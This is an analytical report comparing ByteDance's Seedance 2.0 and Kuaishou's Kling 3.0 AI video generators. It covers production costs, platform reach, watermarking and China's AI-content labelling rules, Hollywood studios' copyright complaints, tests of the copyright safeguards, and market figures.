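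The price per generated second is a poor guide to the cost of a finished film. Higgsfield made *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film, largely with Seedance 2.0 and published its production records. The team ran 115,446 generations and spent $400,000 on computing, or about $3.50 per generation. That comes to about $70 per second of finished film, more than 200 times the $0.30 Higgsfield charges per generated second. Some action scenes in the middle took 4,000 to 5,000 generations each, while a series of scenes near the end took about 10 to 20 each. The team credits a working method it had developed by then, though the later scenes may also have been simpler. Learning to direct the model could save an inexperienced studio far more than Kling's discount would.

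### Did owning Douyin or Kuaishou decide the contest?

Asia Society attributes China's lead in AI video partly to its short-video platforms. These platforms hold enormous amounts of video and data on what viewers like, and their owners can offer a new tool to hundreds of millions of people. By the same reasoning, whichever of ByteDance and Kuaishou has the larger short-video platform would have the advantage.

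Doubao, which Douyin had promoted cheaply, already had 227 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026), so many people encountered Seedance 2.0 in an app they already used. Abroad, ByteDance had CapCut, with a reported 736 million monthly users on phones. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* argues that competitors have either a generator or an editor, while ByteDance has both. An editor may well be a better place than a feed to offer a generator, because people open an editor when they want to make something.

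ByteDance's history is the best evidence against the claim. It owned Douyin, Jianying and Jimeng throughout 2025, when Seedance 1.0 and 1.5 were on sale, but professionals mostly bought Kling. One of them told 36Kr that their company had called the older Seedance models only a few hundred times in a year and had spent most of its money on Kling. After Seedance 2.0 came out, the same company decided to "go all in" on it, although Douyin had changed little between December and February.

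Seedance 2.0 also attracted users without recommendations from Douyin. On one platform that offers several models side by side, Kling had the largest share before February, but Seedance 2.0 then rose to nearly 70% of requests, according to Cheng. Customers there could have switched to any other model on the list. Foreigners had also discovered Seedance through clips on X and YouTube, which ByteDance does not own, when they could not officially use it.

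The queues also limit how much a feed could have contributed in February. When people are already waiting ten hours, sending more of them to Doubao lengthens the queue without producing more clips, though it may have persuaded some to pay for priority.

Seedance's training data included almost no video from Douyin, according to people who spoke to 36Kr. ByteDance instead bought large quantities of film and television, used language models to break them down into scripts and storyboards, and recorded video games for examples of movement. More than 1,000 people worked on evaluating data for Seedance alone. The sources are anonymous, and their account would have suited ByteDance after the alarm over personal data in February. But it is plausible, because shaky phone videos are poor material for teaching a model to light and edit a scene. If the account is right, ByteDance's advantage was the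 money to buy footage and hire people to label it. Some of that money came from Douyin's profits, so Douyin contributed at least indirectly.

The feeds most clearly affected short-drama producers. Every drama on Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, also appears on Douyin. The head of a production company told 36Kr that Hongguo used a multiplier of 60 to 80 to calculate revenue shares for realistic AI dramas, compared with 40 for ordinary filmed ones. A drama of about 100 minutes costs 500,000 to 1 million yuan to film but only 50,000 to 100,000 yuan to make with AI. Producers stopped most of their filming, and many bought Seedance. Liu said Seedance's penetration in the short-drama industry was close to 95% by November.

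ByteDance's platforms therefore created much of the demand for video generators in China. That demand doesn't explain why producers chose Seedance, since Hongguo apparently paid the higher share for AI dramas in general, including those made with Kling. Kuaishou even earned advertising money from ByteDance's success. Hongguo does not let distributors pay for promotion, so they advertise their dramas on Douyin, Kuaishou and WeChat's video service. One distributor's daily spending on these ads for AI dramas rose from a few hundred thousand yuan to several million within months.

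The generators may in turn have affected how much time people spent on the companies' apps. In August, time spent on Douyin was 25% higher than a year earlier, while time spent on Kuaishou was 16% lower, according to figures from the bank Nomura that 刘 cites. Viewing time on Hongguo had also been rising quickly. AI dramas are one possible reason, though Nomura's figures don't separate them from other content in the two feeds.

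## Were Seedance videos free of watermarks?

Some Seedance 2.0 videos had no visible watermark, depending on where the user made them. Developers who used the model through an API could leave the mark off, while paying CapCut users outside China got a visible one. In China, downloaded files must contain a visible AI label unless the user asks for a file without it and accepts certain conditions. The claim that Seedance never adds watermarks, even for free users, comes from a website that uses the model's name but doesn't seem to belong to ByteDance.

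Part of the confusion is that people use "watermark" both for a company's logo, which advertises the service, and for an AI label, which indicates that the clip isn't real footage. A service can drop its logo for paying customers and still have to show the label.

### Who made the claim

According to Seedance.tv's *How to Remove Watermark on Seedance*, no Seedance plan adds a watermark, whereas Kling, Runway and Pika add one to free clips. The site calls itself the official Seedance platform and warns readers about unofficial tools with "Seedance" in their names.

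Seedance.tv is probably one of those tools. When ByteDance released the model abroad, CapCut listed itself, Dreamina and Pippit as the places to use it, and did not mention Seedance.tv. Dreamina, which is part of CapCut's website, also calls itself the official site for Seedance 2.0. Seedance.tv tells people who want clean exports to pay for CapCut Pro "or use a different editor", which would be strange advice from CapCut's owner. Its claim is also inconsistent, with no watermarks promised on "most generations" in the introduction and no watermarks at all in later passages.

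The claim could still be true of the files Seedance.tv supplies. A reseller with API access can request clips without a mark and advertise them as watermark-free. Readers could easily mistake the reseller's choice of setting for ByteDance's policy.

At least one news site also said the February clips had no watermarks, unlike those from OpenAI's Sora. A reporter can tell from such clips that somebody obtained files without watermarks, but not whether free users could.

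*How to Remove Seedance 2.0 (Dreamina) Watermark with Vmake* (Dawson, 2026), dated 13 February, describes a visible Dreamina mark on many Seedance 2.0 videos, often in the bottom right corner. Vmake sells a removal tool, so it benefits if people think the mark is common. The date is a bigger problem, because the model was then on Jimeng but not yet on Dreamina, the international version. Dawson may have used the international name for Jimeng's mark, or may have been describing clips from an older model. Another Vmake article lists "Watermark Issues" among the model's drawbacks, but it isn't independent confirmation.

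ByteDance's statements about the foreign release contradict the watermark-free claim. CapCut promised visible marks, and Dreamina's short description of the model advertises 1080p video, voices and singing, but not downloads without watermarks.

### Visible marks, hidden marks and file records

A visible watermark is part of the picture, like a station logo on television, so it remains when software compresses the video again into a new file. A label that an app displays beside the video belongs to the app and isn't part of the video file.

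Metadata is text stored in a video file alongside the picture. It can include the name of the service that made the clip and an ID number for the clip. Content Credentials, a standard published by the industry coalition C2PA, adds a digital signature to this metadata so that software can detect later changes to it or to the video. Because the metadata is separate from the picture, it may be lost when a program re-encodes the video, and a screen recording won't include it. A clip without this metadata may therefore still be AI-generated.

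An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself. In a simple version, a secret key determines a value w of +1 or −1 for each pixel, and the software changes the pixel's brightness x to

y = x + aw

where a is too small for viewers to notice. To check a clip, a detector with the same key subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its value of w and averages the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel out. In a marked one, the average is close to a.

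The method works because a frame has so many pixels. If brightness varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of s, the average over n pixels varies by chance by only about s/√n. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, so with s = 30 the chance variation is

30 / √921,600 = 30 / 960 ≈ 0.03

A mark with a = 1, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, produces a signal 32 times the chance variation in a single frame. If re-encoding destroys nine-tenths of the pattern, the remaining signal is still about three times the chance variation. Checking 100 frames, each with its own pattern, increases that ratio tenfold.

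A screen recording is a harder test because it can change the picture size and frame timing, and the detector has to align its pattern with both. Current systems often use neural networks trained to add and read the mark under such conditions, but how well they work varies.

| Mark | Who can detect it | After re-encoding | After a screen recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible mark in the picture | Any viewer | Remains | Remains if it was on screen |
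| Invisible watermark | Someone with the right detector | Usually designed to remain | Depends on the system |
| Record in the file's data | Anyone with software that reads the format | Remains only if the software copies it | Lost |

### What users and developers received

Kling's policy is clearer than Seedance's. Kling AI's *Terms of Paid Service* (2026), which took effect on 21 April, list "Watermark removal" as a benefit of membership. Non-members must keep the Kling brand on everything they generate. If a file has no mark, they must state prominently that Kling AI made it, for example in the title. Kling AI also advertises "Watermark-free membership" alongside its free tier.

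Downloads without watermarks therefore gave Seedance no special advantage. Only Ultra subscribers could use Kling 3.0 at first, so if the February terms were similar to the April ones, all of the model's earliest users were entitled to files without the logo.

CapCut at first offered Seedance 2.0 only to paying users, but The Next Web reported that all output would still have visible watermarks as well as Content Credentials. Neither CapCut's announcement nor that report mentions an exception for more expensive plans. For Seedance 2.5, CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) promises "visible AI labels" instead of visible watermarks. This may be only a change of wording, but a label could also be something the app displays next to the clip.

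Developers had the most freedom to leave out the watermark. Cloudflare's page for *Seedance 2.0* lists a watermark setting that is off by default. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine, offered the same option for older models. A sample request in its *video_generation (Doubao-Seedance-1.x series)* turns the watermark off but doesn't show the default. API access to Seedance 2.0 opened on 2 April, according to Preecha's *How to Use Seedance 2.0 API 2026*. From then on, many more companies could supply Seedance clips without a visible mark, and their customers might never learn that the setting existed.

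| User | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free user in China | AI label required in downloads, with an exception on request | Same legal requirement |
| Paying member in China | Same legal requirement | Same legal requirement |
| Free user abroad | No access through CapCut at first | Kling brand mark |
| Paying member abroad | Visible mark, Content Credentials and invisible watermark in CapCut | Download without the brand mark |
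| Developer | Visible mark optional, and off by default at Cloudflare | Unclear |

The Chinese entries show what the law required, but actual files may have differed. It is also unclear whether Jimeng removed its own logo for paying members in February.

### China's labelling rules

The rules are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the internet regulator issued with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting authority. The Measures set out who has to label what. A mandatory technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), covers how to do it. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

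The official Chinese text distinguishes between explicit labels, which people can clearly perceive, and implicit labels, which a service adds to the file's data and people can't easily notice. Services whose output could confuse or mislead the public must add explicit labels. For video, Article 4 requires a prominent label in the opening frame and another in a suitable place around the player. Labels in the middle and at the end are optional, so a screenshot from the middle of a properly labelled clip may show no label. If the service lets users download, copy or export the clip, the file itself must contain an explicit label.

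Article 5 requires an implicit label in the metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, gives the name or code of the service, and includes a number for the individual clip. The standard also reserves a field for security information, such as whether the label is intact. The regulator encourages invisible watermarks but doesn't require them, because they are technically difficult and could be expensive for companies. A clip can therefore satisfy the law with a label at the start and metadata that many ordinary programs could lose.

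A user can ask for a file without the explicit label under Article 9. The service may supply it if two conditions are met:

- The user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it.
- The service keeps records, including information about who received the file, for at least six months.

The service can refuse such a request. Article 9 doesn't prevent it from offering clean files only to paying members, so a "watermark-free" subscription can be legal in China. But the exception covers only explicit labels, so the metadata record has to stay. Users can edit the clean footage, but they have to declare the video as AI-generated and add a label before showing it to the public.

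Article 10 bans people and organisations from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, and from providing tools or services that help others do so. A company that sold a removal tool in China could break this rule even if it never edited a video. The Measures don't define "malicious", so it is uncertain how regulators would treat an editor whose software removed the metadata by accident.

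According to the regulator's explanation of the Measures, any special rules for news publishing, film and television production, and the arts take precedence. A studio making AI short dramas would have to check those rules as well.

### One clip from Jimeng to Douyin

Suppose a user in Chengdu uses Seedance 2.0 on Jimeng to make a realistic 12-second video of a metro station flood that never happened, then posts it on Douyin. Viewers need to know that the clip isn't news footage.

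Jimeng has to put an AI label in the opening frame and another around the player. It also writes the three required pieces of information into the file's metadata. A video saved with the download button must keep both the label in the picture and the metadata.

The user wants to add a title at the start, but the label is in the way, so they ask for a file without the visible label. Jimeng may provide one under the Article 9 conditions. The resulting video is legal, and the user may edit it at home but may not post it as it is.

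When they upload it, the user must declare that it is AI-generated and use Douyin's labelling function. Douyin must provide that function and remind users to declare such content. It also has to check the file, and what it tells viewers depends on what it finds:

| What Douyin finds | What it must tell viewers |
| --- | --- |
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
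| No such metadata, but a declaration from the user | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other signs of AI generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

Viewers of the flood video get the definite warning if the editing software kept the metadata. If the software lost it but the user discloses that the video was made with AI, viewers get the weaker "may be" warning. The user knows best how the video was made, but the warning is weaker because Douyin can't verify the user's statement from the file.

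A user who declares nothing breaks Article 10, but the clip may still go undetected. Without the metadata, Douyin has to recognise the clip from the picture or sound, and the better the generator, the harder that is. ByteDance owns both Douyin and Jimeng, so it could in principle compare uploads with the videos Jimeng has generated. The Measures don't require this, and it wouldn't work for clips made with another company's model.

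In all three cases in the table, Douyin must also add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. If somebody posts the file on Kuaishou, Kuaishou must make the same checks and may find records from both Jimeng and Douyin. An investigator could use those records to trace the clip to the account that made it. If the clip reaches X instead, the platform duties in the Measures help little in practice, because X is not part of the Chinese system.

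### Enforcement in 2026

On 2 February, days before the Seedance test began, Yu Yonghe, an official responsible for China's AI labelling system, defended it in public. Yu, who heads the internet regulator's network management technology bureau, argued that labels turn the questions of what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from into workable rules, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu's article explains how the regulator built the system, but it is weak evidence of how often the rules work or anyone is punished for breaking them.

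Article 13 of the Measures leaves penalties to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities under existing laws. The Measures set no fines of their own, so the consequences for an unlabelled clip depend on which existing law applies.

Authorities can put pressure on companies more easily than on individual users. App stores have to ask whether a new app generates content with AI and check its labelling documents. Companies also have to provide information about their labels when they register algorithms or undergo security assessments, so a service such as Jimeng has to show how it labels videos to get approval to operate. These checks don't catch a user who gets a video without a watermark and posts it without declaring that it was made with AI, which is how the flood video is more likely to mislead people.

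### The invisible watermark in CapCut

For the foreign release, ByteDance did more than Chinese law requires. CapCut announced "invisible watermarking" for Seedance 2.0, on top of its existing visible marks and Content Credentials, to help ByteDance identify videos made with the model and act against them, even after people have shared or altered them elsewhere. CapCut presented the watermarking as new, so the Seedance clips that spread in February may not have had it.

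Viewers can read the visible mark without any software, and other platforms can read Content Credentials. The invisible watermark can still identify a clip after the credentials are gone, but only someone with a detector can read it. CapCut described it as a way to help "us" identify content and did not promise a public detector, so a newspaper checking a suspicious video may have to ask ByteDance.

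CapCut also gave no figures for how often the detector misses a Seedance clip or wrongly flags another video. Even a small error rate matters on a large platform. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 videos would flag 1,000 a day if the platform checked 10 million genuine uploads daily.

TikTok already combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own declarations, which have helped it label more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, according to C2PA. Labelling is therefore possible on a huge scale, but the share of AI videos that TikTok misses would be a better measure of success.

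The most obvious gap in watermarking is videos made through resellers. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* says Seedance 2.0 has an invisible watermark, but that it is unclear whether CapCut's safeguards extend to videos made through other companies' APIs. If ByteDance adds the invisible watermark inside the model service, a reseller's clip should have it even when the visible one is off. If CapCut adds it afterwards, the clip could have no watermark at all.

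## Viral clips, the suspended voice function and the film studios' complaints

Seedance 2.0 became famous largely through users' unauthorized clips of film stars and well-known characters. Five Hollywood studios sent letters about the clips, and in August 2026 ByteDance signed an agreement with the studios' trade association. Kling 3.0 came out days before Seedance 2.0 with many of the same abilities but caused no comparable dispute.

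### The first week in China

Two well-known Chinese creators publicly praised Seedance 2.0 on Monday, 9 February, two days into its test. Feng Ji, producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called it "the strongest video generation model on the planet", as Lu reported. Pan Tianhong, known online as Tim and founder of the video channel MediaStorm, called the results "terrifying" and predicted that an "AI tsunami" would sweep away traditional film production, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

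Pan's review quickly drew millions of views. Other users posted short fantasy scenes, such as the kung fu master Ip Man fighting Iron Man, cats beating up Godzilla, and a schoolboy dunking on LeBron James. By the official launch on Thursday, the topic had more than 70 million views on Weibo, China's main microblogging site. That total covers all posts about Seedance and can count the same person many times. Several demonstration clips passed one million views outside China, Lu reported, and some on Weibo drew millions.

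Elon Musk replied "It's happening fast" to an X post about Seedance 2.0 (Jungco, 2026, *ByteDance Launches Seedance 2.0 AI Video Model to Rival OpenAI, Google*). People in China compared Seedance with DeepSeek, which had surprised the world a year earlier. Both were Chinese models that foreigners suddenly wanted around the Lunar New Year. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because anyone could download DeepSeek's model, while ByteDance kept Seedance closed and at first offered it only in China.

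### A photograph that produced a voice

Pan's review also worried people because the model generated speech almost identical to his own from a photo of his face, with no recording of his voice, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Sixth Tone reported that the model also recreated his office and showed him from behind, using a single photo.

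Jimeng's operators announced the same day that they would stop accepting realistic pictures and videos of people as references. Jimeng and Doubao also began requiring anyone who wanted a digital double to record their own face and voice live. In the announcement, Jimeng's operators mentioned user feedback and a "healthy and sustainable creative environment", but did not explain where the voice came from. In *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026), the research firm Trivium China interpreted the change as an attempt to limit risk in advance.

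The voice was probably a side effect of how the model works rather than a separate function that ByteDance could switch off, although TechNode calls it a "feature" that the company suspended. ByteDance blocked the photographs that triggered it, but that alone would not remove anything the model had learned about a person's voice.

The obvious explanation is that the training data included Pan's videos. Seedance generates picture and sound together, so if the same face appears with the same voice in hundreds of training clips, the network can learn to associate them and then generate the voice from a photo of the face. This could have happened with Pan, who has published many videos of himself.

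One demonstration doesn't prove it, though. A face gives clues to a person's sex and age, so a model trained without any data on Pan could still generate a suitable voice, and people who expect a resemblance tend to hear one. The office is harder to attribute to chance, unless the photo showed part of it.

A better test would have compared 20 popular video hosts with 20 people who have no videos online. For each person, listeners would hear the generated voice and try to pick the person's real voice from five recordings of people of the same sex and similar age. Guessing would identify about 4 of the 20 in each group. If listeners identified 18 of the hosts and only 4 of the others, training on the hosts' videos would be the best explanation. ByteDance restricted the photos so quickly that outsiders had little chance to try this.

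Even a clear result would not show where ByteDance got the videos. Pan posts publicly on Bilibili, which ByteDance doesn't own. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence for the fear Caixin described, that ByteDance had trained the model on its own users' data without permission. The model could have learned Pan's voice even if the training data contained almost no Douyin video, as the insiders told 36Kr.

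### Tom Cruise against Brad Pitt

The Irish film-maker Ruairi Robinson made the clip that alarmed Hollywood. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reports that on 11 February he posted an AI-generated fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt on X and wrote that it came from a two-line prompt. In his other clips, the artificial Cruise fought zombies and humanoid robots.

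Rhett Reese, a co-writer of *Deadpool & Wolverine*, responded: "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." He expected that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film indistinguishable from a Hollywood production. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope*, was less worried. He found the footage much more impressive than other generators' output, but still called it "slop", the usual insult for mass-produced AI content.

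Newsweek reported on 20 February that Aron Peterson, a software developer and creative professional, questioned whether AI had invented the fight or ByteDance's system had used filmed footage behind the scenes. Seedance's website showed several reference videos, including one of stuntmen fighting in front of a green screen. If the system started from footage like that, the performers would supply the choreography and the model would only have to change their faces, clothes and surroundings.

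Robinson's description doesn't settle whether the fight was generated from text alone, because a two-line prompt can also accompany an uploaded video. But Peterson's evidence showed only that Seedance could work from an uploaded video, not that it did so here. A fight generated from text is plausible given how well Seedance scored for motion in ByteDance's own test. The answer matters most to stunt performers, because somebody still has to perform the fights if the model needs filmed ones to copy.

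### What spread from Kling 3.0

No comparable view counts seem to exist for Kling 3.0. Its launch coverage mainly described new functions, and the best-known examples were Kuaishou's own demonstrations. Asia Society discussed both models as a challenge to Hollywood, but the viral samples it highlighted came from Seedance. No Kling clip seems to have become a news story like the Cruise and Pitt fight.

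### The complaints in order

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, criticised ByteDance in a public statement on 12 February. Disney was the first studio to send ByteDance a letter, on 13 February, and four others soon did the same. Most of these were cease-and-desist letters, which demand that the recipient stop doing something and usually imply a lawsuit if it doesn't.

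| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February | MPA | Publicly told ByteDance to stop infringing copyright |
| 13 February | Disney | Sent the first studio letter |
| By 15 February | Paramount Skydance | Sent a letter |
| 16 February | ByteDance | Promised stronger safeguards |
| 17 February | Netflix | Sent a letter threatening "immediate litigation"; Warner Bros. Discovery had already sent one |
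| By 20 February | Sony Pictures | Sent a letter |
| 20 February | MPA | Sent its own letter and asked for an answer by 27 February |
| 17 March | Two US senators | Published a letter asking ByteDance to shut Seedance 2.0 down |
| 17 August | MPA and ByteDance | Signed a memorandum of understanding |

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Disney alleged that ByteDance had used Disney's works to develop the model without paying, and that the model reproduced Disney's characters. Disney's lawyer, David Singer, called this a "virtual smash-and-grab" and listed clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*.

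The accusation about characters is much easier to support, since anyone can watch the clips. The clips are less specific evidence about the training data. A model that draws Darth Vader accurately must have learned his appearance somewhere, but it could have learned it from trailers, pictures of toys or fans' photographs instead of the films.

Copyright protects the studios' characters but not Tom Cruise's face. In the United States, actors mainly rely on state laws against the unauthorized use of their likeness, so the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had its own reason to object. The union belongs to the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that on 13 February urged authorities to use "every legal tool at their disposal". Japan's government also opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation*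 (2026).

Paramount accused ByteDance of "blatant infringement" of properties including *Star Trek*, *South Park* and *Dora the Explorer*. ByteDance responded on 16 February (Republic World, *ByteDance Vows to Curb Unauthorised IP Use on AI Video Tool*, 2026). It said that it respected intellectual property and was working to prevent the unauthorized use of works and likenesses "by users". It did not describe the new safeguards (IP Helpdesk, *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash*, 2026).

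Netflix blamed ByteDance as well as its users. Netflix's director of litigation, Mindy LeMoine, wrote that ByteDance had promoted videos based on *Bridgerton* through its own social media accounts, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as a 'High-Speed Piracy Engine'*. If so, ByteDance could hardly claim to be unaware of such clips. Netflix also wanted ByteDance to cut off other companies' access to the model. Sony objected to the release itself. Its general counsel, Jill Ratner, wrote that the "deliberate decision" to launch without suitable protections was telling, according to TheWrap's *Sony Joins Hollywood's Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance*.

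The MPA's cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance was its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The association wrote that it needed "far more than general statements" and that its investigators were still finding infringing clips. ByteDance paused the foreign release in March while its engineers added safeguards, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026).

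### The senators and the nine-cent shot

In a letter, Senators Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, called ByteDance's promises a "delay tactic". They urged the company to shut down Seedance 2.0 and remove unlicensed works from its data (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, 2026). The letter put political pressure on ByteDance but could not compel it to act.

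Some of the senators' details need care. They dated the Cruise and Pitt fight to the first 24 hours after the launch on 12 February, but Robinson had posted it the day before. They also repeated a creator's claim that Seedance had copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents. At the price Volcano Engine published in March, about $0.137 a second, nine cents buys

0.09 / 0.137 ≈ 0.66 seconds

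of 720p video. The creator may have used cheap trial credits or a lower resolution, so the claim could be true. It is still a poor guide to what such a shot normally costs, especially as the price of one successful attempt leaves out the failures.

### An agreement, but no announced licence

The August 2026 memorandum covers ByteDance's video and image models, including those in TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said months of talks had produced "meaningful guardrails" and that both sides would strengthen them further, according to VideoAge International. Engadget's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026) reports that the MPA also credited Seedance 2.5, then less than three weeks old, with better protection.

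ByteDance agreed to a framework for keeping protected material out of users' clips. Neither side published the detailed terms, according to *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026). Nothing in the announcement suggests that ByteDance paid the studios or received permission to use their characters. By contrast, Disney's 2025 deal with OpenAI licensed Disney material for Sora and included a planned $1 billion investment.

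The memorandum didn't settle a lawsuit either. No major studio is reported to have sued ByteDance over Seedance, despite Netflix's threat. Studios had already shown they were willing to go to court by suing the image generator Midjourney and the Chinese video company MiniMax.

The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* warned in February that enforcing copyright against a Chinese company might be nearly impossible. The studios probably had more leverage than that implies, because ByteDance wanted to sell Seedance to Americans through CapCut and so had more reason to negotiate than a company that only served users in China.

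YouTube creators have sued ByteDance, accusing it of copying millions of videos to train its video generators. In October, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. The judge found it plausible that the copying had harmed the creators and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the accusations, if true, could support a case. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names an earlier ByteDance model, MagicVideo, as an example, so the case may reveal how the company collected video without revealing what went into Seedance 2.0.

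### How well the safeguards work

A video service can check the written prompt, the uploaded files and the finished clip. Blocking uploaded faces is relatively easy, since the software only has to detect that a face is present. Characters are harder to block because a user can leave out Spider-Man's name and ask for an acrobat in a red and blue suit with a web pattern, which a name filter would miss. Checking the finished clip could catch this, but only after the service has paid to generate the video.

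The reseller 302.AI tested the business version of Seedance 2.0 in April, after the main safeguards were in place. In *实测 Seedance 2.0*, its testers compared the model with Kling 3.0 Omni on six tasks and used the first result each time. Five of the tasks involved faces, characters or other material from existing works:

| Request | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 Omni |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn a picture of the actor Tony Leung Ka-fai into a gangster scene | Refused | Made the clip |
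| Show the singer Billie Joe Armstrong at a concert, based on a picture | Made the clip, but the singer looked clearly different | Made the clip |
| Make a handbag advert with a picture of a model | Refused pictures that showed a face, even one generated by AI | Made the clip, with badly distorted hands |
| Show Pai Mei, a white-browed kung fu master from older films, from a written prompt | Made the clip | Made the clip |
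| Show two sports cars racing on Mount Akina, from a written prompt | Made the clip and added an unrequested shop name | Made the clip |

The handbag advert shows the drawback of blocking every face. Nobody's rights are at stake when a face is invented, but the filter either couldn't distinguish invented faces from real ones or wasn't designed to. An advertiser with a real model's permission would have had the same problem without access to ByteDance's more expensive service for authorized faces.

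The race shows the opposite weakness, because a few details in a harmless-looking prompt were enough to bring back part of a protected work. Mount Akina and the black-and-white Toyota in the prompt come from *Initial D*, a Japanese comic about a tofu seller's son who races at night. The prompt didn't mention a tofu shop, but Seedance put the name of one on the car, with one character wrong. The model had evidently learned the connection, and no filter blocked the result.

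One attempt per task is too few to measure how often the filters fail, but other testers also found gaps. In March, The Next Web described reports that inventive prompts could still produce characters that strongly suggested a real person or protected figure without matching exactly.

By August, the MPA was publicly praising the safeguards. This is some evidence that they worked, because the MPA had been ByteDance's harshest critic, but it published no failure rate and was announcing its own agreement at the time. Refusals remained a problem in Seedance 2.5 and lowered its score in SuperCLUE's October test.

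### Why Kling drew fewer complaints

Stricter rules at Kling do not explain why the studios paid it less attention. In 302.AI's April test, Kling accepted a picture of Tony Leung Ka-fai that Seedance refused. Kling may have been stricter in February, but a company seldom loosens such a filter while a rival is in trouble for having too little protection.

The difference in publicity is a better explanation. Disney and the MPA both relied on clips that users had posted on social media, and the MPA referred to videos "publicly attributed to Seedance". More people could experiment with Seedance because Kling 3.0 was at first open only to top subscribers, and clips of film stars easily drew attention. Once one clip had become famous, reporters and studio lawyers could search for Seedance by name.

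Seedance may also have been better at imitating films, and a closer imitation is more alarming to a film's owners. For the Pai Mei scene, 302.AI's testers wanted the look of a 1970s Shaw Brothers kung fu film. They found that Seedance reproduced it closely, while Kling's picture looked modern and digital.

ByteDance's size and its ownership of TikTok probably made it a more attractive political target, which would help explain the senators' letter. They are a weaker explanation for the studios' behaviour, since the studios had sued the much smaller MiniMax. ByteDance was also not unusual in launching first and adding protections later. Asia Society noted that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all allowed copyrighted characters when they first released image or video models.

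### Film-makers and creators in China

Chinese film-makers received Seedance more warmly than Hollywood did. The director Jia Zhangke, known for realistic films about ordinary people in a changing China, posted a video that remade classic scenes from his own work. He said he had made it with Doubao, one of the apps that offered Seedance 2.0. Because the scenes were his own, the video raised fewer questions of consent than Robinson's, which depicted two actors who had no part in making it.

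State media treated the model as a national success. The Global Times wrote that film-making was entering an era in which "one person can make a film", Lu reported. Some commentators were pleased that foreigners were looking for ways around access barriers to use a Chinese product, and called it "reverse export".

People who already made AI videos for a living had more mixed feelings. Tang, a creator who works closely with Jimeng, told Sixth Tone that she could now make a one-minute video in about half a day, down from three or four days. That helped her short-video account, but she also ran an account that taught people how to make such videos, and an easier tool made her technical knowledge less valuable. She thought creators would need distinctive characters and identities.

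Rights were a concern in China as well. After AI-generated fight scenes with the Hong Kong actor and director Stephen Chow circulated online, his agent publicly asked whether they were an infringement. Sha Lei, a professor at Beihang University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, defended the limits on real faces as a necessary protection against misuse. Those limits were the first restrictions on Seedance. ByteDance had introduced them on 9 February in response to a Chinese creator's demonstration, three days before the MPA's first statement.

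## Revenue, market share and other Chinese competitors

In the second quarter of 2026, Seedance was probably earning more than three times as much as Kling. Kuaishou has published Kling's revenue for most quarters, but ByteDance isn't listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish revenue for Seedance. Every comparison therefore relies on outside estimates of Seedance's revenue.

### The February rally and Kuaishou's shares

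Shareholders of other companies were the first to profit from Seedance 2.0. Caixin reported that shares in the Chinese online-fiction companies COL Group and IReader rose by the maximum allowed in a day on Monday, 9 February, and kept rising on Tuesday. The daily limit is 20% for COL Group, which trades on Shenzhen's ChiNext board, and 10% for IReader, which trades in Shanghai. Investors presumably expected cheap video to make the companies' novels more valuable.

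Kuaishou was not among the gainers Caixin named. The prices it paid to buy back its own shares give a rough idea of how they did over the year. The averages below follow from the totals in its results and, for the third quarter, from the earnings call reprinted in ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026):

| Period in 2026 | Price per share |
| --- | --- |
| January to 27 May | HK$47.6 on average |
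| 28 May to 19 August | HK$44.0 on average |
| July to September | About HK$36 on average |
| 20 November | HK$20.42 at the close |

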